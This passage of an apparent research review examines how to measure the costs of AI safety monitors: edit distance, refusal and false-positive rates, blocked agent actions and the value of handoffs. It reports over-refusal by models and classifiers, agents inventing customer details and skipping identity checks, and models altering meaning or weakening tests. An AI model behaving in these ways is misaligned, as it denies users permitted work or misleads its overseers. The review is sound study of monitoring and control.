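People can read both versions and judge whether the second still serves the purpose of the first. This is slow, so researchers often give the job to a language model. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested how well that works by changing the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 passages, such as by replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four models judged each altered sentence twice, once with the rest of the passage unchanged and once with the rest reworded.

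The models missed the same altered sentence far more often when the whole passage was reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages with only the planted change, but 60 of 77 full rewrites. It approved one rewrite even while mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Across the four models, the rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. This is a problem for evaluating monitors that rewrite whole answers, because edit distance is least useful for those outputs and a judge would help most.

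Kaliutau's judges did much better when given a short checklist that covered things like certainty, frequency and negation. DeepSeek's wrong approvals fell to 1 of 78, though Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The experiment did not include faithful full paraphrases, so we don't know how many good rewrites the checklist would make a judge reject. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other ways, which a reviewer suspected in 20 of 24 rewrites.

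### RARR and what came after it

An influential early attempt to combine these ideas came from Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*. Their system searches the web for evidence about a model's answer and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. To score how well an edited text y preserves the original x, they multiply two numbers:

preservation = intent(x, y) · max(1 − d(x, y) / |x|, 0)

The intent score is 1 if human annotators say that the edit completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. The other factor is based on character-level Levenshtein distance. An edit that changes the purpose therefore scores 0, however small it is. This handles the missing "not" as long as the annotators notice it. But the paraphrase would still score only about 0.17 with a perfect intent score, if we count by word instead of by character.

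Like any measure of interference, preservation needs a measure of success beside it. Gao and colleagues use attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and combine the two by their harmonic mean:

F = 2 · A · P / (A + P)

Here A is attribution and P is preservation. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. An editor could reach perfect attribution by replacing the answer with a retrieved web page, but if its preservation were 0.10, its combined score would be only 0.18, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average. An evaluator of safety monitors could replace A with the share of outputs that are safe.

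Papers still compared their methods against RARR three years later, for example *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025). No single score has clearly replaced RARR's preservation measure, which multiplied a score for meaning by a score for edit distance. Newer work tends to report the two separately, using claim retention or claim tracking for meaning and a better-calibrated edit distance for unnecessary changes.

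### Models that change too much

A monitor that asks a language model to repair an answer relies on that model to leave the rest alone. The best evidence on whether models do so comes from code, because tests can establish whether a repair works. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 working programs and planted one or two small bugs in each, so they knew a minimal repair in advance. If C is the broken program, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit is

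E(M) = D(M, C) − D(G, C)

with D counted in code tokens, such as names and operators. They computed it only for repairs that passed the tests. In one case a one-line fix was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195 when the prompt only asked the model to fix the function. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" cut it to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The instruction is easy to add and worthwhile, but it is far from sufficient because it removed only about a third of the excess on average.

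Training had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 − E(M) for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failure. Compared with a version rewarded only for correctness, the model had a lower excess on kinds of bugs it had not seen in training (0.050 against 0.189) and fixed slightly more of them. Training the model to imitate perfect minimal repairs worked much less well. It then fixed 93% of bugs of familiar kinds but only 46% of bugs of unfamiliar kinds.

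Three experienced developers also compared pairs of working repairs. Excess edit distance agreed with the majority on which repair was easier to review in 95% of decided cases, and on which was more faithful to the original in 97%. Edit distance is accurate here because the tests have already removed the repairs that don't work. It is a good measure of unnecessary change once a separate check has covered the meaning.

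The same design would suit safety monitors. An evaluator could plant a dangerous sentence in a sound answer, let the monitor repair it, and subtract the size of a known good repair from the size of the monitor's edit. With the five-word correction as the reference, deleting the sentence gives an excess of about 0.06, and the full paraphrase gives about 0.79. But the reference is not always the only good repair. In an audit of 100 large code edits, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

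#### Prose

Results for prose are similar, but they also show that asking for fewer edits can leave more errors uncorrected. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, asked models to correct the grammar of learners' sentences. Telling the small model Qwen3-8B to make only minimal edits raised the share of its edits that were right from 45% to 56%, but the share of errors it corrected fell from 47% to 28%. The share of errors corrected fell for all seven models, by between 6 and 22 percentage points. A safety monitor with the same tendency would leave dangerous sentences in place. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, reduce unnecessary edits without training by generating several corrections and keeping only the edits that enough of them share.

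Some models change a text's meaning even when asked only to fix its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

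The training reward matters as much as the instruction. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editor trained to make documents more readable. Without a penalty for lost meaning, the editor cut texts to 55% of their length and scored 0.62 for retained meaning. With penalties for lost meaning and changed length, it kept texts at 97% of their length and scored 0.93. The version that cut more also improved readability more, so a developer who compared only readability scores would have picked the wrong version.

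#### Anonymisation

Text anonymisation is closer to what a safety monitor does, because the editor has to remove certain information and keep the rest. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), human annotators judged separately whether each text was private enough, still served its task, kept the main meaning, and was free of invented content. One method protected privacy well but did badly on usefulness and meaning, while another kept texts fairly useful but often invented content, a difference that a single similarity score could hide.

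*Tau-Eval* (2025) found that the loss of usefulness varied widely by task. It reached 42% for one model on hate-speech detection, probably because the model avoided reproducing the hateful content. The system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) masks sensitive passages and rewrites only those, and its results suggest that this keeps texts more useful at a similar level of privacy.

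*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) applies the same idea to a safety guard, which masks the riskiest words in a prompt and fills in safer ones. It reports the share of prompts that become safe at each rewrite budget, which is the amount of text the guard may change. This curve is more informative than a single average distance because it shows how much safety improves as the guard changes more of the text. But the judge checked only whether the new prompt was safe, so a rewrite could count as a success even if it asked for something else entirely.

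### Matching the measure to the intervention

| Intervention | Suitable text measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | None; the distance is close to 1 whatever the draft said | How often it happens and what the user loses |
| Truncation | Share of sound claims that came after the cut | Whether the harmful part got out before the cut |
| Redaction | Words removed outside the faulty passage | Whether the remaining sentences still mean the same |
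| Rewriting of one sentence | Excess edit distance from a known good repair | Every number and negation in the new sentence |
| Rewriting of the whole answer | Claim tracking, with weakened claims counted separately | A sample of human judgements, using a checklist |
| Regeneration or fallback | Retention of sound claims | New claims that were not in the draft |
| Changed tool call | Field-by-field comparison, such as recipient, file and amount | Whether the changed call still does the user's task |

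Edit distance is especially misleading for regeneration, because the model samples a new answer from scratch. If two unmonitored answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.7, a distance of 0.7 between the draft and the regenerated answer is not evidence that the monitor changed anything of substance.

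## Intervention rates and the loss of task utility

Text measures describe one intervention at a time. Anyone who runs a monitor also needs to know how often it intervenes, how often it does so by mistake, and how much the mistakes reduce task utility. Publications usually report these as percentages, but often don't make clear what they are percentages of.

### Ten thousand answers

In this invented example, a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The monitor catches 90 of the unsafe answers and also flags 1% of the 9,900 safe ones.

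| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The table gives three different rates:

- **Intervention rate**, the share of all answers in which the monitor intervenes: 189 / 10,000 = 1.89%.
- **False positive rate**, the share of safe answers in which it intervenes: 99 / 9,900 = 1%.
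- **Mistaken share**, the share of its interventions that hit a safe answer: 99 / 189 = 52%.

This monitor leaves 99% of safe answers alone, but most of its interventions are mistakes, so it can look good or bad depending on which figure is reported.

The mistaken share depends heavily on how rare unsafe answers are. If u is the share of answers that are unsafe, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false positive rate, then

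mistaken share = f(1 − u) / (f(1 − u) + cu)

With the same monitor, the mistaken share is 9% if one answer in ten is unsafe and 92% if one in a thousand is. Developers usually test monitors on sets with many unsafe cases because they need them to estimate c. The mistaken share in such a test will be far lower than on a live service, where unsafe requests are rare.

The false positive rate doesn't depend on u, but it does depend on which safe answers are in the set. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 safe answers are about chemistry or medicines, and 80 of the 99 false positives are among those 200. The overall rate is then 1%, but it is 40% for people who ask about those subjects and 0.2% for everyone else.

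The intervention rate also depends on whether we count answers or sessions. If false positives occurred at random in 1% of answers, 18% of harmless sessions with 20 answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice, false positives tend to cluster by subject, so fewer sessions would be affected, but those sessions would be interrupted repeatedly.

### Rates from live services

Anthropic has published intervention rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, monitors that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version fit for deployment raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also increased computation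 by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe therefore raised an alarm about 110 times as often as the system called for an intervention, so an evaluator who counted alarms would greatly overestimate how intrusive the system was.

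Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation and describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", 87% lower than before. But Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all queries refused, including any that the system was right to refuse. Since nearly all queries are harmless, 0.05% is still a good upper limit for the false positive rate. It doesn't measure the share of refusals that were mistaken, which could be 5% or 95%.

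The 87% drop also compares a share of queries with an increase in a share of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, with four systems measured in the same unit:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
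| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation, not by 87%. The final system refuses more queries than the two intermediate ones, but it uses much less compute and attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences in refusals may reflect different traffic.

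A developer can also choose the intervention rate by making the classifier more or less sensitive. For many of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, before measuring how well it resisted attacks. Using the same flag rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can be made to catch more by flagging more.

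#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic says safeguards for Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with a rate of 0.05% of queries without knowing how long the sessions were. The percentages differ by a factor of about 100, but if a session contained 100 requests, as a long programming session might, and flags occurred at random, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 5% of sessions.

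Fable's safeguards also covered far more subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Fable was therefore unusable for nearly all of a biologist's biology questions, whatever the average intervention rate across sessions. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports complaints from customers and researchers that the safeguards could trigger on the first turn of a conversation.

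These rates also change over time. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. It now promises fewer on its current help page, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes, the company can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them switched on can change. A published rate should therefore include a date and a version.

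### Tests for over-refusal

Live traffic contains few harmless requests that look dangerous, so researchers create them for testing. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000. A model's refusal rate on such a set is a kind of false positive rate for unusually difficult cases, so it will normally be much higher than the false positive rate in everyday use.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that describe the same task with different targets. In one set, the three requests are for a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

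A low refusal rate could mean that a model judges risk well or ignores it. Three of the models failed to refuse even a separate set of prompts that called for refusal. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false positive rate. A system that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests, which suggests that it mainly refused more of the harmless ones.

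J is more informative than a refusal rate, but it does not account for how rare unsafe requests are. The monitor in the 10,000-answer example has a J of 0.89. Another monitor that caught 95% of unsafe answers and flagged 5% of safe ones would have a slightly higher J of 0.90. On the same 10,000 answers, it would catch five more unsafe ones but wrongly flag 396 more safe ones.

The score also depends on which refusals the researchers treat as correct. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of a treatment, so a model that helps with the riskiest requests in *RefusalBench* is not necessarily making a mistake. And a yes-or-no label misses partial help. Nine of 18 leading models often hedged on these requests but still gave some help.

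Such tests usually measure the model and its monitor together. The same reason code accompanied 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the way Anthropic serves its models, not from case-by-case reasoning.

Even a very low refusal rate can include refusals on important questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules and law, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused only nine questions, or 1.7%. But refusals across the tested models tended to concentrate in questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

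### When is it a mistake to stop an agent?

Refusals can be especially damaging for agents, because one refused step may end the whole job. If a job has ten steps and the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one, about 60% of jobs will run without a wrongful block. How many of the other 40% fail depends on how well the agent recovers.

Deciding which interventions are mistakes is also harder. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a monitor that looks for evidence behind every tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether details such as names and amounts come from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. If a user asks to "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent proposes to send him $30, the first check should stop the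 call.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a baseline that only prompts a language model to check whether the proposed action is misaligned, meaning it departs from what the user intended. They ran both with 11 language models and averaged the results.

| Recorded agent runs | Baseline | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on 34 runs that annotators judged aligned | 10.9% | 14.5% |
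| Interventions on 326 runs that completed their tasks correctly, at least in part | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Misaligned runs missed, first data set (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, second data set (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |

ProvenanceGuard looks more intrusive than the baseline on the first row and far less intrusive on the second. The contrast is even larger with GPT-5 as the underlying model, where ProvenanceGuard's intervention rate was about six times the baseline's on aligned runs (7.1% against 1.2%) but less than a third of the baseline's on successful runs (13.2% against 45.2%).

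Part of the explanation is that the rows cover different kinds of runs. Two annotators read the 34 aligned runs and found every action justified, so any intervention there was unnecessary. The 326 successful runs only had to match the benchmark's expected actions, which an agent can do by a lucky guess. Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Sam, the company has two Sams, and the agent happens to pick the right one. A monitor that asks "Which Sam?" interrupts a successful run, but many users would welcome the question. She and colleagues therefore treat the second row as a measure of the burden on users, not as a false positive rate.

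The sample of aligned runs is also small. The difference of 3.6 percentage points corresponds to about one run in 34 and was not statistically significant. The researchers caution that there may be no real increase, or that the test may have been too small to detect one. The evidence that ProvenanceGuard interrupts successful runs less often is much stronger, because its rate was lower with all 11 models.

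The share of interventions that would be unnecessary in practice depends on how common misaligned runs are, so neither row shows it. In the first data set, 148 of 182 runs were misaligned, and only about 5 of ProvenanceGuard's roughly 150 interventions were unnecessary. If only one run in a hundred were misaligned, about 94% of its interventions would be unnecessary at the same error rates.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

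A monitor for agents judges one action at a time, but the user cares about the whole task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which Dantas and colleagues review, reports that few tasks were both safe and correct when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. The full results don't support the conclusion that the blocking ruined the tasks.

Sah and colleagues tested two small models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop, with and without a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier hardly affected the share of tasks completed, which was 21.2% without it and 21.5% with it. The share completed safely was 0.0% without the verifier and 0.6% with it.

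The agent mostly broke the rules by inventing customer or order numbers. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the benchmark counted the task as a success because the final database was correct.

The results for the other model, GLM-4-9B, show why such successes need a separate count. On airline tasks, its overall success rate fell from 28.7% to 25.3% with the verifier, as safe successes rose from 0.7% to 4.7% and unsafe ones fell from 28.0% to 20.7%. These differences are close to the margin of error, but taken at face value, the verifier lowered utility by 3.4 percentage points if every completed task counts and raised it by 4 if only safe ones do.

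The clearest drawback in this study was the extra computation. The systems with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process. They also had a separate planning step, so the verifier caused only part of the increase.

#### Gains and losses in the same runs

Average success rates can also hide tasks that the safeguard made worse. Dai and Wang (2026) looked for such losses in individual runs with *AgentGuard*, which gives a programming agent rules drawn from past failures, such as not weakening a test just to make it pass. AgentGuard only adds instructions and can't intercept actions, so it is not a monitor in the sense used here, but a monitor's losses could be counted the same way.

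Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. Each task mixed legitimate work with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. Three reviewers judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
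| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules made 129 runs safer, and 100 of these lost no legitimate work, so the agent was not simply refusing everything. But 55 runs lost some legitimate work. The number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell only from 147 to 126, a difference that was not statistically significant. This difference understates the losses because improvements in some runs can offset them, and a run that was already incomplete can lose more work without changing the count.

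Full success, which required the agent to behave safely and complete all the legitimate work, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. An agent that usually mishandles the dangerous step has a lot to gain from better rules. However, every task in this test contained a dangerous step. Most ordinary programming tasks don't, so the gains would be rarer there, while the agent might still refuse legitimate work. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

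### When blocking helps the task

*Reason Less, Verify More* provides the strongest evidence here that a monitor can improve task performance. Its airline agent used tools that carried out any properly formed command, even one that the airline's policy prohibited. If the agent cancelled an ineligible booking, the tool reported no error and the task failed. Silent failures of this kind made up 78% of the agent's failures.

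The researchers added four simple programs, or gates, that compared each proposed change with the database and the policy before it took effect. GPT-4o mini's success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

To see where the gain came from, let p be the share of tasks on which a gate blocks something, s₁ the success rate on those tasks with the gates, and s₀ the success rate on them without. The gates then change the overall success rate by about

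p · (s₁ − s₀)

The gates blocked something on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. This accounts for about 10 points of the overall increase of 12.4 percentage points. The rest came from tasks where the gates blocked nothing, and that increase could easily be due to chance.

The same reasoning applies to a single action if s₁ is the chance of finishing the task after a block and s₀ is the chance if the action goes ahead. The difference, s₁ − s₀, is a simple form of intervention value, which is the expected utility of intervening minus that of letting the model continue. If the action would certainly ruin the task, s₀ is zero, so a block can't make the outcome worse and helps whenever the agent recovers. If the action is harmless and necessary, s₀ may be high, and a block usually lowers the chance of finishing.

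This explains why two studies of airline agents found such different effects. An ineligible cancellation leaves the database wrong, so preventing it can save the task. Skipping an identity check, one of the violations that Sah and colleagues counted, can leave the database exactly as the benchmark expects. Blocking that shortcut protects customers but can't raise the success rate, because the benchmark already counts the shortcut as a success. Blocking unsafe actions therefore doesn't always reduce utility. The effect depends on what the blocked action would have done to the task and on whether the agent can find a permitted way to finish.

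Several results from the gates study show where the benefit stops:

- In a shop where the tools already rejected forbidden commands, the gates had nothing to add. Success went from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, mostly because a faulty gate blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted.
- On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five runs. The gates had prevented the violation, but the agent never found another route.
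- With the more capable GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result has not been repeated and the true gain could be close to zero. Three tasks went worse after a gate intervened.

The gates also varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it acted, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. About 20% of interventions across the four gates were mistaken, yet the overall success rate still rose. A correct block improves the success rate only if the agent can still finish the task. The gate that stopped changes to the number of passengers was right all nine times, but the agent completed slightly more tasks without it, though that difference may be due to chance.

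## Comparing a correction with what would have happened without it

To find out whether a block helped, an evaluator has to know how the same task would have gone without it. Many monitors for agents act on a risk score, which estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. A high score suggests that the agent is likely to fail, but not that the monitor can help.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two invented cases in which the agent has the same risk score, 0.82, and the monitor can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger agent, or quit. In Case A, the stronger agent can still finish the task, so the monitor should hand it over. In Case B, no agent can finish the task any more, so a handoff would only use more resources and the monitor should quit. A rule that uses only the score must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one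 of them wrong.

### The definition of intervention value

Let h be the history of a run so far and a an action that the monitor can take. U(h, a) is the utility that results from taking a at that point, after subtracting costs. It is random, because the agent may behave differently each time. Its average over the possible outcomes is

Q(h, a) = E[U(h, a)]

The intervention value of an intervention i is then

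τ(h, i) = Q(h, i) − Q(h, continue)

A risk score estimates something else, the probability that continuing yields no positive utility:

p_fail(h) = Pr(U(h, continue) ≤ 0)

Only τ depends on what the intervention would achieve. Zhang and colleagues call τ the intervention's "advantage" and use "intervention value" for Q(h, i) alone. A monitor that chooses between intervening and continuing needs τ, the difference in value between the two.

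In the main experiments, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. A handoff subtracts 0.05 and each further step subtracts 0.01. Suppose that in both cases continuing would fail after five more steps, giving a utility of −1.05. If a handoff in Case A succeeds after ten steps, its utility is 0.85, and τ, the difference between the two utilities, is 1.90. If a handoff in Case B fails after ten steps, its utility is −1.15 and τ is −0.10. Quitting in Case B has a utility of 0, which is higher than either option, so a monitor with more than two actions has to compare the utilities of all of them.

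### Accurate alarms that make agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested what happens when a monitor acts on predicted failure. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. Given one failing and one successful example from new tasks, the critic gave the failing one a higher risk score about 94% of the time. When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning.

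In a comparison of the same tasks with and without the critic, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the same critic and intervention.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails by itself, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

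p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. Intervening should therefore help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best intervention. The inequality is just arithmetic, so the real finding is that a small pilot correctly predicted the direction of a larger test. The gain was close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

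The harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. One agent, asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated interventions used up the agent's steps.

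Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to correction. Their data only partly support this. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B could answer 58 by itself, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It must therefore have repeatedly interrupted at least 36 runs that would have succeeded. The critic ranked runs well, but its cutoff for intervening did not exclude these runs. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a critic that intervened only on failing runs would have raised MiniMax-M2.1's success rate to 68%. Better predictions would have prevented the damage, but even then the intervention would have helped little.

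Jain and Vedam's *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) separates these two factors with a calculation. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs, and an alarm restarts 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If restarts never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 35 points with the same alarm accuracy.

Experiments with simulated robots also show that whether a failing run can be recovered depends on the available intervention. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted 66 failed runs from many saved points. In 14 of them, there was at least one point from which the robot had, by a cautious estimate, at least even odds of recovering by simply continuing. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised this number to 34, though the same script made recovery less likely in some other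 settings.

An agent's reaction to a warning is also poor evidence that the warning helped. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents on digital office tasks could consult a model that predicted the consequences of their actions. The agents changed their action after 88 to 95% of consultations, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases assessed. When the predictions could block actions, GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score rose from 64.4 to 74.5, but its task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Averaged over the models, blocking also used about six times as many tokens on these tasks.

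### Prefix branching

One weakness of comparing whole runs is that two runs of the same agent can differ by chance. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in one attempt, but 68% in at least one of two attempts. Running it again would therefore turn about a quarter of its failures into successes and about a fifth of its successes into failures, even with no monitor involved. These differences cancel out on average, but they make it hard to tell which interventions helped.

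Zhang and colleagues instead compare the available actions from the same point in the same run. Ordinary logs can't support this comparison because they record only the outcome of the action taken. Their method, prefix branching, works as follows:

1. Run the agent without the monitor and record every step.
2. Choose a decision point. The part of the run before it is the prefix.
3. Reset the environment and replay the prefix, keeping the replay only if it matches the original step by step.
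4. Carry out each available action from that point in a separate branch, and let each branch run to its end.
5. Record the utility of each branch.
6. Subtract the utility of the monitor's chosen action from that of the best action. The difference is the monitor's regret at that point.

If u(h, a) is the recorded utility, c(h) the action that the monitor chooses and N the number of decision points, the average regret is

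regret = (1 / N) · Σ [max u(h, a) − u(h, c(h))]

where the maximum is over all available actions. In Case A, with the utilities above, a monitor that hands off has a regret of 0, one that quits has 0.85 and one that continues has 1.90.

The recorded branches can also serve as training data. The finished monitor doesn't branch and has to choose based on what it can observe, such as the step number and the agent's last action.

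#### What the branches showed

The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a built-in expert planner that took over after a handoff. Zhang and colleagues used the same inputs, learning method and procedure for choosing cutoffs for every version of the monitor that predicted a single quantity, and changed only which quantity it learned to predict. The version that predicted two utilities needed a different decision rule.

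| What the monitor learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
| The utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| The utility of intervening minus that of continuing | 0.152 |
| The utility of intervening | 0.094 |
| The utilities of intervening and continuing, separately | 0.069 |

Predicting the difference worked less well than predicting the utility of intervening, probably because the difference alone doesn't show whether both options are worse than quitting. The expert was also so capable that when it couldn't finish a task, the original agent usually couldn't either. When Zhang and colleagues limited the expert to two or three steps, predicting only the utility of intervening did worse on average than predicting failure, but predicting both utilities still did better.

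Among decision points with a risk score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale, so no cutoff could separate them.

Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. It adjusts a score so that, for example, events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. One standard method cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The method rescales the scores without reordering the cases, so every cutoff on the new scale has an equivalent on the old one.

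Zhang and colleagues then tested the monitors on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Act on predictions learned from branches | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The monitor trained on branches intervened less often and completed more tasks. An intervention rate would have shown only that it was less intrusive.

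#### How far the results reach

The utilities depend on penalties that Zhang and colleagues chose. Quitting immediately scores almost as well as the best monitor because a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. If failures scored 0 instead, the same runs would score about 0.29 for the monitor trained on branches, 0.21 for the one that predicts failure, and still −0.01 for quitting immediately. The monitor trained on branches beats the other under both scorings, but the case for using either monitor depends on the penalty for failure. In the offline ALFWorld tests, the monitor trained on branches also beat the one that predicts failure under all 25 combinations of penalties that Zhang and colleagues tried.

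The large reductions in regret come from tests that used an expert planner, which most real services would not have. The online test used a realistic handoff, but it did not show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at the right time.

Gains were also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention had the same model check its work and answer again. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the check on GSM8K with one that always gave the right answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak self-check was the main obstacle on that benchmark.

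The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out actions that can't be undone, such as sending a real email. Running both the original agent and the intervention to the end took about twice as long as running the agent alone. But in a separate test, running only a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches preserved 92% of the gain.

### Applying the comparison to chat answers

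Evaluators can compare text corrections in the same way as task handoffs, even though deleting a sentence is very different from handing off a task. The request and the finished draft take the place of the prefix, and "continue" means delivering the draft unchanged. The comparison may even be easier for text, because the evaluator has both versions and doesn't need to reset an environment.

With π(y | x) and M(y) as before, let u(x, y) be the utility of delivering answer y to request x. The monitor's average value on that request is

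V(x) = Σ π(y | x) · [u(x, M(y)) − u(x, y)]

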